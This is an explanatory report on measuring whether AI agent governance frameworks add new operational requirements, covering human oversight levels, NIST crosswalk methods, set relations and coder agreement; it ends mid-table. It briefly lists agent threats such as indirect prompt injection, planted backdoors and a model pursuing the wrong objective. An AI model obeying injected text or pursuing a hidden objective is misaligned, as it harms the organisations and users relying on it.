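# Measuring Novelty and Redundancy in AI Agent Governance Frameworks

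## AI agent governance frameworks and what would make one new

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and act through tools with limited human supervision. A framework is any published document that sets out how organisations should govern or secure AI, whether from a parliament, a standards body, a security group or a company. Since 2025, all these kinds of publisher have issued frameworks for agents, and much of the content overlaps. An organisation choosing a framework, or a regulator considering writing another, needs a way to tell which ones add a duty that someone can carry out and check, and which repeat older documents.

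### What counts as an agent

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of agents. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Nannini and colleagues treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. A system that looks up an order, issues a refund and closes the ticket is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot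 that only drafts a reply to the refund request is not.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no consensus definition of an AI agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead places agents on two scales: the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow, and its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define "agent" either. Nannini and colleagues argue that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the law covers them without using the word. A comparison of frameworks that relies on searching older texts for "agent" will therefore miss requirements that already apply to agents.

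### Why the documents multiplied

Agents became useful quickly, and companies were quick to deploy them. In February 2026, NIST launched a standards programme with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which described agents that could work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites KPMG figures in which deployment rose from about 11% of organisations in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third.

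Legislation and standards have lagged behind AI agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the publication dates of 18 frameworks with the arrival of agents as a product. The binding frameworks were completed before agents emerged or just as they did. Only four of the 18 covered agents directly, and all four date from 2025 or later. Agents arrived in roughly eighteen months, whereas regulation and standards work takes years. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework. Publication dates alone can't show whether an older framework applies to agents, because a general duty can cover a technology its drafters never saw.

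Regulators have left some gaps that other publishers could fill. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), US bank regulators explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their general risk management instead. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

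Publishers disagree about how much of the problem is new. NIST separates the risks that agents share with all software, such as flaws in authentication, from those that come from the model. The latter include hostile text that an agent reads and then obeys (indirect prompt injection), poisoned training data, planted backdoors, and an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective. IMDA calls the risks "familiar" because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both, though it adds that these weaknesses can show up differently in an agent's planning and tools. The responses to NIST's request for information fall somewhere between these views. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report equally wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that basic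 cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. Because the respondents chose to take part, their answers are better evidence of their own views than of the whole field's. If they are right, a typical agent framework should contain many adapted requirements and few without precedent.

### The kinds of document

The number of agent governance frameworks depends on what counts as one, so published counts can differ without contradicting one another. Raji and Bashir recognise only one framework dedicated to agents, Singapore's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four reputable guides. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists six instruments, two of which, the EU AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, are about AI in general. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies of all kinds.

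It helps to sort the documents by what they can make an organisation do. Four general instruments come up again and again as points of comparison. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes three of them:

- The EU AI Act is a binding law that places duties on those who supply and use AI systems, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring and credit scoring.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the way an organisation manages AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, and accredited bodies can certify organisations against it.
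- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

The remaining one, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is older and covers information systems in general rather than AI. Usually known as SP 800-53, it is a catalogue of safeguards from which an organisation selects what it needs.

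The other kinds of framework are looser. OWASP, a non-profit software security community, publishes ranked lists of threats. Governments issue guidance without legal force. Companies and academics publish their own proposals, such as the audit firm Eticas's taxonomy, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe.

| Kind of document | Example | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | European Union | In force 1 August 2024 |
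| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 |
| Voluntary risk framework | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | 26 January 2023 |
| Control catalogue | SP 800-53, Revision 5 | NIST | September 2020, latest release August 2025 |
| Threat list | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | 2026 edition |
| Government guidance | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | IMDA | 20 May 2026 |
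| Company or academic proposal | Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy, version 3.0.0 | Eticas | July 2026 |

Different kinds of governance documents make different kinds of statements. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) contrasts four sources: OWASP names risks, NIST calls for standards, Microsoft enforces rules while the agent runs (through a software toolkit), and Vietnam, which has had its own AI law since March 2026, mandates conformity. Comparing these as lists of interchangeable items will produce errors. Dhiman criticises many published crosswalks, the tables that link the elements of one framework to those of another, for doing this. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests to how an organisation manages AI, but does not prove that a particular system complies with the AI Act.

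### One idea at four levels

Human oversight appears in nearly every document about agents, which makes it a good test of what agreement between frameworks amounts to.

At the most general level, human oversight is a principle. It states a goal but names no particular action, so endorsing it need not change what anyone does. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles recognised human oversight as a critical element of AI governance, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. IMDA likewise holds that humans must remain accountable for agents.

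An operational requirement states who must do what, to which system, in a way that can be checked. Article 14(1) of the AI Act meets most of this definition. It requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This specifies the class of system and what must be done, but auditors could disagree about what counts as effective oversight. Article 14(5) is much easier to check because it sets a minimum number of people, which an auditor can count. An organisation that uses a high-risk system for remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum uses.

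A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that meets a requirement. IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before it makes a payment or permanently deletes data. It illustrates such a control with CodeBuddy, the coding agent of the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs the user's approval to edit them or run shell commands. Approval for edits lapses at the end of the session. A command that looks suspicious needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that type of command.

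The distinction between requirements and controls is old in security. In SP 800-53, NIST describes controls as ways to meet requirements that come from laws, policies, standards and business needs. In Revision 5, NIST also removed the responsible party from each control statement. A control from the catalogue therefore becomes an operational requirement only when someone specifies who must satisfy it.

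The most concrete level is the evidence artefact, a record such as a log or test report that an auditor can use to judge whether a control works. For approval checkpoints, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposed action, and how long they take to respond. Very few overrides may mean that staff are approving actions without checking them, and very fast responses may mean that they have stopped reading. Neither measure is conclusive alone. For example, a well-built agent would also produce few overrides. Evidence also varies greatly in strength. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether overseers catch errors. Two companies with the same legal duty and the same approval screen could therefore differ in their evidence, if one has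 only a completed checklist and the other has measured how often its overseers catch errors.

Many frameworks stop before they reach the concrete levels. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, coded 24 recent sources by hand and concluded that governance documents define obligations but leave open where in a running system an approval threshold applies, or what evidence would let someone reconstruct a disputed action. They offer four yes-or-no questions for any requirement:

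- Observability: can the system observe the event before or at the moment of action?
- Decidability: is the rule crisp enough for a machine to apply?
- Timeliness: can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability: can someone later reconstruct what happened from logs or signatures?

A requirement that meets the criteria of observability, decidability and timeliness is a candidate for enforcement while the agent runs. If it fails any of those but meets attestability, auditors should check it instead. "A person approves every payment above a set amount" meets all four. "People can effectively oversee the system" fails decidability, and a human has to judge it. The test is based on a reading of the literature and one worked scenario, not experiments, but it helps decide whether a sentence in a framework is an operational requirement or a principle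 worded like one.

The four levels explain how two documents can agree on a principle and still call for different measures. Suppose a company uses an agent to match faces against a watchlist, and one trained employee approves each match. The company has a human checkpoint before a high-stakes decision, much as IMDA recommends, but it falls short of Article 14(5), which requires two people to verify the match. If the company added a second verifier but let the same agent delete records without approval, it would meet the two-person rule but ignore IMDA's advice on irreversible actions. A comparison at the level of principle would score the two documents as identical on human oversight.

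### Novelty against a baseline

A framework is new only in comparison with something. The baseline is the set of existing documents against which one judges it, and novelty is what the framework's operational requirements add to that set. For a framework F and a baseline B:

*share of new requirements = requirements in F that nothing in B contains ÷ all operational requirements in F*

The share excludes principles from both its numerator and its denominator. It is undefined for a framework that consists only of principles or only of a list of threats, because such a framework has no operational requirements to count. The document may still be valuable, but it needs a different measure, such as coverage, the fraction of threats on an outside list that it addresses.

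The result depends heavily on the choice of B. Take three invented documents, X, Y and Z, with seven different requirements among them.

| Requirement on the organisation that runs the agent | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person responsible for each agent | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Log every tool call | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Obtain human approval before irreversible actions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Limit each agent to the tools its task needs | ✓ | | |
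| Test for hijacking before deployment | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Withdraw an agent's credentials when it retires | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Let agents exchange only structured messages | | | ✓ |

Z has five requirements. Compared with X alone, three of them are new (60%). Compared with Y alone, only the responsible person and the structured messages are new (40%). Compared with X and Y together, only the structured messages are new (20%). Because the share depends on the baseline, a publisher who wants Z to look original can compare it with few frameworks, and a critic who wants to dismiss it can compare it with many.

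Order of publication has a similar effect. If X appears first, then Y, then Z, and each document is compared with everything published before it, Y scores 50% and Z scores 20%. If Z comes out before Y, Z scores 60% and Y scores zero. The three documents contain seven different requirements in either case, so the order changes only which publisher gets credit for them. A low score is therefore a poor measure of how carefully or independently a document was written.

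Frameworks change after release, so a usable baseline has to name versions as well as titles. IMDA added the advice on override rates and response times between version 1.0 (January 2026) and version 1.5 (May 2026), and NIST added controls to SP 800-53 in August 2025. Publication order also doesn't reliably show whether one framework's drafters had read another. Nannini and colleagues note that OWASP's list for agents arrived after the drafting cycle of the European cybersecurity standard meant to support the AI Act, and that the standard's working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect it. If the final standard overlaps with OWASP's list, a comparison by date will count the overlap as repetition, even where the drafters reached the same point independently. Most of the draft standards in that programme were still confidential in early 2026, so an outsider could not have included them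 in a baseline.

### Four outcomes for a requirement

Counting each requirement as either new or not new misses most of the ways frameworks can relate to each other. Suppose the baseline's only requirement is that a company must have a person approve any payment its agent makes above a set amount. A later document might contain any of the following.

- "A human must sign off an agent's large payments." This restates the baseline. A company that already complies has nothing to change.
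- "The person who approves a large payment must record a written reason." This makes the baseline more specific. The duty is the same, but a company could meet the old version and fail this one.
- "A person must also approve any permanent deletion of data." This extends the baseline, because it carries the same duty to a further kind of action. An extension can equally reach a further kind of system or organisation.
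- "The company must withdraw an agent's credentials when it retires the agent." This is new. Nothing in the baseline corresponds to it.

A requirement is redundant, relative to a baseline, when it only restates. The share of new requirements counts only those with no counterpart in the baseline, even a vaguer or narrower one. It is therefore a cautious figure. A framework full of sharper versions of old duties could score close to zero and still give its readers plenty of work, so anyone who publishes the share ought to publish the other three counts next to it. (Analysts who build crosswalks use a finer set of labels for the links, called relation types.)

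Guidance on an existing law is a natural place to look for more specific requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline devoted to Article 14, and its usefulness to a company depends on how precisely it defines "effectively". Where an older document does not cover agents, its requirements are more likely to be extended than made more specific. If a bank regulator applied the April 2026 model-risk guidance to the agents it now excludes, it would be extending old practices to different systems. IMDA describes its own framework in similar terms. It builds on the authority's 2020 general AI framework, on the premise that existing principles still hold but need translating into practice for agents.

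Legal force makes it harder to classify requirements as new or redundant. When a legislature copies a sentence from voluntary guidance into a statute, the content stays the same, but companies that could previously ignore it now face penalties. The simplest remedy is to sort requirements by content and record separately whether each one is legally binding.

### When redundancy is useful

Restating a known control can still help readers who never saw the original. "Least privilege", the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, is a long-standing cybersecurity practice, and NIST lists it among those that organisations already apply to agents. IMDA repeats it in guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, and advises enforcing it on the tools themselves because an instruction in the agent's prompt is easier to get around. A product manager buying a customer-service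 agent may well read a short IMDA guide but is unlikely to open a federal control catalogue.

Some publishers openly intend this kind of carrying-over. Six cyber agencies from five countries wrote joint guidance for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The July 2026 edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), strongly recommends fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model. It also adds a limit of its own, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That same month, Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reported on a toolkit from more than 30 chief information security officers, who had met weekly to write guidance for their peers. Counting new requirements would miss most of the purpose of such documents, though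 comparing texts cannot show whether they reach their audience.

Overlap can also save work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched a single risk, the leaking of personal data, to seven outside frameworks, some closely and some only in part, and argue that one set of test results can then serve as evidence under all seven. They also argue that the field needs several frameworks, because developers, auditors and policymakers each need the material arranged differently. Eticas sells audits and publishes a taxonomy designed to connect other frameworks, so it has an interest in there being several. The argument about arrangement is still sound, but it better supports presenting one set of requirements in several ways than having several sets with slightly different wording. With several sets, someone at each company has to work out whether the differences in wording matter.

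## How a crosswalk between two frameworks is built

The usual way to sort a framework's requirements into restated, more specific, extended and new is to build a crosswalk. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), usually cited as NIST IR 8477, sets out NIST's method for building one. It deals with cybersecurity and privacy, though Scarfone and her colleagues expect the approach to work for any kind of content.

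One objection to existing crosswalks is that many show only that two items are related. For example, a table may link a standard's "Identity Governance" control to the account management control in SP 800-53 without showing whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. The user then has to read both documents to find out, which a crosswalk should make unnecessary.

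The method has three steps:

1. State the use case, including the types of element to compare.
2. Choose a mapping style.
3. Compare the elements in pairs and record each relation, with the rationale for it.

Before mapping everything, Scarfone and colleagues advise mapping a representative sample and asking other experts to review it, which reduces individual bias and inconsistency.

### The use case and the elements

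A use case states who will use the crosswalk, why they want it, what types of element it links, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is. For a study of novelty, a one-sentence use case might read: "Compliance staff at a company that already meets SP 800-53 need to know which requirements of a new agent framework would create more work for them, and the crosswalk must cover every requirement in that framework."

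The last clause departs from NIST's usual advice. Scarfone and colleagues consider an exhaustive mapping unnecessary in most cases and recommend recording only the strongest direct links. That suits readers looking for related guidance, but in a study of novelty, a missing link could mean either that the requirement is new or that the mapper skipped a weak match. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference*, which documents a machine-readable format for crosswalks, tells users not to infer anything from what a mapping leaves out. New requirements therefore can't be counted from the gaps in an existing crosswalk. Each requirement needs its own row, marked "no relationship" where the coder looked for a match and found none.

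Frameworks contain several types of element, including principles, requirements, controls and roles. Scarfone and colleagues warn that mixing types in one mapping can confuse its users, and suggest separate mappings instead. A crosswalk used to measure the share of new requirements should include only operational requirements from the new framework.

The mapper also has to choose a level of detail. SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, and some controls have further "enhancements". Mapping to families is quick but gives the user little information. Almost any rule about what an agent may open or change would match the access control family, so it would look redundant regardless of what it required. Mapping at the lowest level can take too much work. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a document with 10 high-level, 100 mid-level and 1,000 low-level concepts. Comparing a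 20-requirement framework with all 1,000 low-level concepts would mean considering 20,000 pairs.

### Mapping styles

NIST defines four styles. Its name for the simplest is "concept crosswalk", although many people call any table of this kind a crosswalk.

| Style | What each link records | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two elements are related, with no further detail | Pointing readers to more information; first drafts |
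| Supportive | One element helps to achieve the other | Similar or strongly related types of element |
| Set theory | How far the content of two elements overlaps | Two similar documents, such as two versions of a standard |
| Structural | One element is part of another | The hierarchy within a document |

The supportive style has labels for "supports", "is supported by", "identical", "equivalent", "contrary" and "no relationship". A mapper can add that the supporting element is only one example of how to achieve the supported one, is an integral part of it, or must come before it. The supportive style is the only one of the four with a label for conflict. Suppose one framework requires a company to keep every prompt its agent receives for a year, and another requires it to delete customers' personal data after 30 days. A mapper using the set theory style can show at most that the two requirements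 overlap, but one using the supportive style can label them "contrary" to show that the company may not be able to meet both.

The set theory style is the natural choice for measuring novelty because most of its labels show which side has the extra content. But Scarfone and colleagues recommend it where few pairs merely intersect, and an agent framework will probably intersect often with a catalogue written for information systems in general. They also note that software can convert every other overlapping set relation into a supportive one, but not "intersects with", because that label doesn't show what the overlap consists of. A coder who uses "intersects with" should write down what the baseline doesn't cover.

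Deleting the labels from a set theory mapping turns it into a concept crosswalk, but adding labels to a concept crosswalk requires rereading both texts.

### The five set relations

The table below compares five invented requirements with one baseline element: "Log every tool call and review the log monthly." Each label describes how the new requirement relates to the baseline element.

| Relation | New requirement | What it adds |
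|---|---|---|
| Equal | Record each use of a tool and check the record every month | Nothing |
| Subset of | Log every tool call | Nothing |
| Superset of | Log every tool call, review the log monthly and store it where the agent cannot edit it | Protected storage |
| Intersects with | Log every tool call and every message between agents | Logging of messages |
| No relationship | Withdraw an agent's credentials when it retires | The whole requirement |

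Equal and subset requirements restate existing ones. Superset and intersecting requirements add something, but the label doesn't show whether they make an existing duty more specific or extend it to more actions or systems, so a coder has to record that separately.

Extensions are also hard to label consistently. Suppose the baseline requires a person to approve large payments, and a new framework requires a person to approve deletions. A coder who compares the actions will choose "no relationship", while one who compares the kind of duty will see human approval in both and choose "intersects with". Either choice is defensible, but it affects the share of requirements counted as new, so the coders need a written rule before they start.

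Every set relation also needs a rationale, which states what the mapper compared:

- Syntactic: the wording, word for word.
- Semantic: the meaning, which takes some interpretation.
- Functional: the results of carrying out the two elements.

The same pair of statements can get different labels under different rationales. Scarfone and colleagues compare a statement about managing identities and credentials in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework with a nearly identical one in its Privacy Framework. One refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The statements intersect under a syntactic rationale, because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are equal under a semantic rationale if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents.

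The same two controls can even get opposite labels, depending on whether they are compared by wording or by function. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, a guide to the same machine-readable format, compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above" (TLS is a protocol that encrypts network traffic). By wording, the guide classes the shorter control as a subset, because the longer one requires everything the shorter one does and more. By function, the guide classes it as a superset, because four versions of TLS would satisfy it and only two would satisfy the longer one.

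NIST does not apply the functional rationale consistently. In an example from Scarfone and colleagues, managing and protecting physical access to assets is a functional superset of managing physical access to data and devices. The more demanding statement is the superset here, but it is the subset in the TLS example. Comparing duties makes sense for measuring novelty, because "superset" then always means that the new requirement is more demanding. A crosswalk should state which convention it follows.

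### NIST's public catalogue

NIST also collects finished crosswalks in a free online catalogue, described in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024). Each entry compares a NIST publication, the "focal document", such as SP 800-53 or the Cybersecurity Framework, with another document, the "reference document". The catalogue accepts the concept crosswalk, supportive and set theory styles. P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for software supply chain risk, reported in February 2026 that the programme had accepted its crosswalk to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

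Under the procedure in NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), anyone with expertise in a document can submit a crosswalk. The developer fills in a spreadsheet template and posts the result on a public website. NIST screens it and opens it to public comment for 30 days, and the developer then has another 30 days to respond. Crosswalks therefore have a common format, a named author and a version number, which make comparisons easier to repeat.

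NIST does not necessarily agree with every link in the crosswalks it lists. When a third party maps a non-NIST document, NIST calls the entry "unilateral" and does not validate its assertions. A company's crosswalk from its own agent framework to SP 800-53 would be unilateral. Where several crosswalks cover the same pair of documents, Keller and colleagues generally prefer those that NIST has validated, those by the document's owner, and those that label their links. An owner probably knows the document best, but may also want it to look original or, if the owner sells compliance services, compatible with other frameworks.

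The programme's rules may also push crosswalks towards overlap. Developers can score the strength of each relation from 0 (not related) to 10 (equal), with no set method for choosing the number. NIST tells them to seek the highest score when they select the rationale and relation. This instruction helps readers find matches, but a coder who follows it when two labels seem equally reasonable will undercount what is new.

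### A worked example

For a hypothetical agent framework with 20 operational requirements, a coder compares each requirement with every element of a baseline framework and keeps the closest relation.

| Closest relation to the baseline | Requirements | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 30% |
| Subset of | 7 | 35% |
| Intersects with | 4 | 20% |
| Superset of | 1 | 5% |
| No relationship | 2 | 10% |

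If only unrelated requirements count as new, the share of new requirements is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If partly new requirements also count (the four that intersect and the one superset), the share is (2 + 4 + 1) ÷ 20, or 35%. Both figures come from the same texts and the same labels, so a claim that a framework is "10% new" or "35% new" means little without the counting rule.

Analysts can also give partial credit. NIST's machine-readable format has an optional coverage score. An equal link counts fully, and other links count as "an appropriate fraction" chosen by the mapper. If each of the five partly new requirements counts as half new, the share is 4.5 ÷ 20, or 22.5%. That figure depends on an arbitrary weight, although it looks more precise than the other two. Publishing the five counts is better because readers can then apply their own rule.

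The convention for "subset" matters even more. If the coder had followed the TLS example and labelled requirements by the range of systems that would satisfy them, the seven subsets would be stricter than the baseline and the single superset would be looser. The new and partly new requirements would then number 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 out of 20, or 65%. A reader with only the table of labels could not tell whether 35% or 65% was right.

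### Splitting and merging requirements

The share of new requirements is based on a count, so it changes when someone splits or merges requirements, even if a company following the framework would do the same work. If the publisher of the invented framework splits each of its two unrelated requirements into three shorter ones, the strict share rises from 10% to 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. If the publisher merges the two into one, the share falls to 1 ÷ 19, or about 5%.

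NIST tells developers to split any element of the reference document that has more than one main topic. The format reference also advises mapping individual statements within controls where possible. NIST says this can replace an "intersects with" label with relations that support more inference.

In the worked example, splitting also removes the need to choose between 10% and 35%. Suppose each of the five partly new requirements contains one old duty and one new duty, and the other 15 contain one duty each. Seven of the framework's 25 duties are then new, so the share is 28% under either counting rule. Real requirements won't always divide so neatly, and coders can still disagree about where one duty ends. Applying a rule such as "one actor and one action per requirement" to the whole framework before any matching at least stops people from choosing the boundaries to suit the result.

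### Requirements that several elements cover together

A crosswalk that compares requirements one pair at a time can miss redundancy. For example, a new framework might require a company to test every agent for hijacking before deployment. One element of the baseline already requires this test for customer-facing agents, and another requires it for agents used only by staff. The new requirement is a superset of each element, so it looks partly new in both comparisons. But if every agent belongs to one of the two groups, a company that already meets the baseline has nothing more to do.

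The new requirement R is not a subset of either baseline element, B₁ or B₂, but it is a subset of their union, B₁ ∪ B₂. Splitting R by action doesn't help because it contains only one action, so the coder has to check whether any combination of baseline elements would satisfy it. NIST's spreadsheet template pairs two single elements in each row, but the newer machine-readable format lets a mapper link one set of controls to another.

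If the baseline as a whole covers two of the five partly new requirements in the worked example, the broader share falls from 35% to 25%. The strict share stays at 10%, because a requirement that overlaps with no single element can't overlap with a combination of them.

### Links through a third document

Publishers often map their frameworks to a widely used catalogue such as SP 800-53, which makes it tempting to join two such crosswalks and skip the direct comparison. The shortcut can fail. Let each number stand for one duty:

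*A = {1, 2}, H = {2, 3}, B = {3, 4}*

Framework A intersects with framework H because both contain duty 2, and H intersects with framework B because both contain duty 3. But A and B have no duty in common, so chaining the two mappings through H would wrongly suggest that they overlap.

The opposite error, missing a real overlap, is just as easy to make. If A and B both consist of duties 1 and 2, and H contains only duty 3, neither A nor B links to H even though A and B are identical. Similarly, two new frameworks could contain the same requirement about agents while the older catalogue contains nothing like it, and a comparison through the catalogue would then show no link between them.

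Chaining two crosswalks sometimes supports a valid inference. If A is a subset of H and H is a subset of B, then A is a subset of B. If A equals H and H equals B, then A equals B, provided both crosswalks used the same rationale and compared the same versions. But if A and B are both subsets of H, they may be identical, overlapping or unrelated.

The OLIR catalogue has a tool that generates chained links. In an example from Keller and colleagues, a requirement in SP 800-171, NIST's standard for protecting sensitive government information held outside government, links to a control in SP 800-53, which links in turn to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. The result is a list of four places to look. Keller and colleagues describe such links as neither "verified nor authoritative", and warn that even with an "equal" link, implementing one element does not necessarily mean complying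 with the other.

A study of other kinds of document gives some idea of how often chaining goes wrong. In *Lost in Translation?*, Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues joined pairs of links between large structured vocabularies in biomedicine, cultural heritage and library cataloguing, then had experts check the results. They used only links between terms with the same or nearly the same meaning, which should chain well. In biomedicine, 94% of the original links were correct, as were 92% of the chained links. Across all three fields, the proportion of chained links that were correct ranged from 74% to 92%. Among chained links between an art thesaurus and a general English dictionary database, only 56% were correct when the wording of the two terms had little or no resemblance.

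Chaining therefore works reasonably well for near-synonyms. The study did not test concepts that merely overlap, but the logic above suggests that they would chain less well. In its vocabulary for linking thesauri, the web standards body W3C uses the label *skos:closeMatch* for concepts similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches. W3C chose not to let this label carry over from one link to the next, to avoid "compound errors".

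### Direction

A crosswalk from A to B can't serve as a crosswalk from B to A. The labels are easy to reverse, since "subset of" becomes "superset of" while "equal" and "intersects with" stay the same, but the share of items with a counterpart can differ in each direction. Suppose the baseline in the worked example has 50 elements, and the framework's 18 related requirements link to 15 of them. Then 90% of the framework's requirements have some counterpart in the baseline, but 70% of the baseline has no counterpart in the framework. A company that read "90% overlap" as applying in both directions could adopt the framework and wrongly assume that it had nearly met the baseline too.

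Direction also determines which gaps a crosswalk can show. NIST's template starts with a row for every element of the NIST document, so a NIST element with no match shows up as an almost blank row. An unmatched element of the other document gets no row, and NIST tells the developer only to answer "No" in the field for whether the crosswalk is comprehensive. In the worked example, with SP 800-53 as the baseline, the two wholly new requirements would be missing from the table, and that "No" would be the only sign of the omission.

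A study of novelty should therefore start from a complete list of the new framework's requirements and look for each one in the baseline. Scarfone and colleagues recommend also examining pairs in the opposite direction, even for a one-way crosswalk, because this sometimes reveals relationships the mapper missed.

### Whether two coders agree

All these labels are judgements. Keller and colleagues list inconsistent opinions among the problems of comparing documents by hand. The standard check is to have two people label the same requirements independently and measure how often they agree.

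Raw agreement flatters the coders, because two people who assigned labels at random would still match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the formula:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)*

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

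Suppose two coders sort the 20 requirements into three groups. The first coder's totals match the worked example.

| | Second coder: nothing new | Second coder: partly new | Second coder: wholly new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: nothing new | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| First coder: partly new | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| First coder: wholly new | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 requirements, so pₒ is 0.75. Chance agreement is the sum of the products of their shares for each group: (0.65 × 0.45) + (0.25 × 0.35) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.40. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.58, which is "moderate" agreement on the commonly used Landis and Koch scale.

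Two coders with moderate agreement can still report very different results. The first coder would report that 10% of the framework is wholly new, or 35% counting partly new requirements. The second would report 20% and 55%. The second coder sees more novelty in every disagreement, which suggests that the two are applying different rules rather than making random mistakes. It helps to publish each coder's percentages next to kappa, and to calculate both before the coders discuss their differences.

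*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that kappa falls when one category dominates, which is normal in security coding. Suppose two coders each label 18 of 20 requirements as old and two as new, and agree on 17 of the old ones and one of the new ones. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.44. Studies of agent frameworks could easily have this problem if most requirements are redundant, so they should report raw agreement as well. Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, although confusing "equal" with "subset" matters less than confusing "equal" with "no relationship". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for less serious disagreements.

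Few published control mappings appear to report agreement between coders. Scarfone and colleagues recommend expert review of a sample but don't ask for an agreement statistic, and the template for NIST's catalogue has no field for one. A reader of a typical crosswalk therefore can't tell whether a second coder would have produced the same table.

The closest figures come from related tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), raters scored AI security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point 96.7% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalised larger disagreements. Raters repeatedly had difficulty scoring safeguards that the documentation described but no automated check enforced. Coders comparing frameworks face a similar problem when a text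 describes a good practice without clearly requiring it.

Tordai and colleagues measured agreement on a task closer to mapping, in which experts sorted links into six categories, including exact, broader, narrower and related matches. Kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 across the three fields. But the experts were judging pairs of terms such as "cranial skeleton" and "skull". The meanings of such terms are more settled than that of a duty to oversee an agent "effectively", so agreement on control mappings may well be lower.

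## What published crosswalks have found

Published comparisons of AI frameworks almost always report broad agreement. How strongly that agreement indicates redundancy depends on whether the comparison counted principles, topics or controls. The oldest comparisons counted principles.

### Reviews of ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies issued 18. Jobin and colleagues coded the texts for recurring themes and identified eleven principles.

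| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
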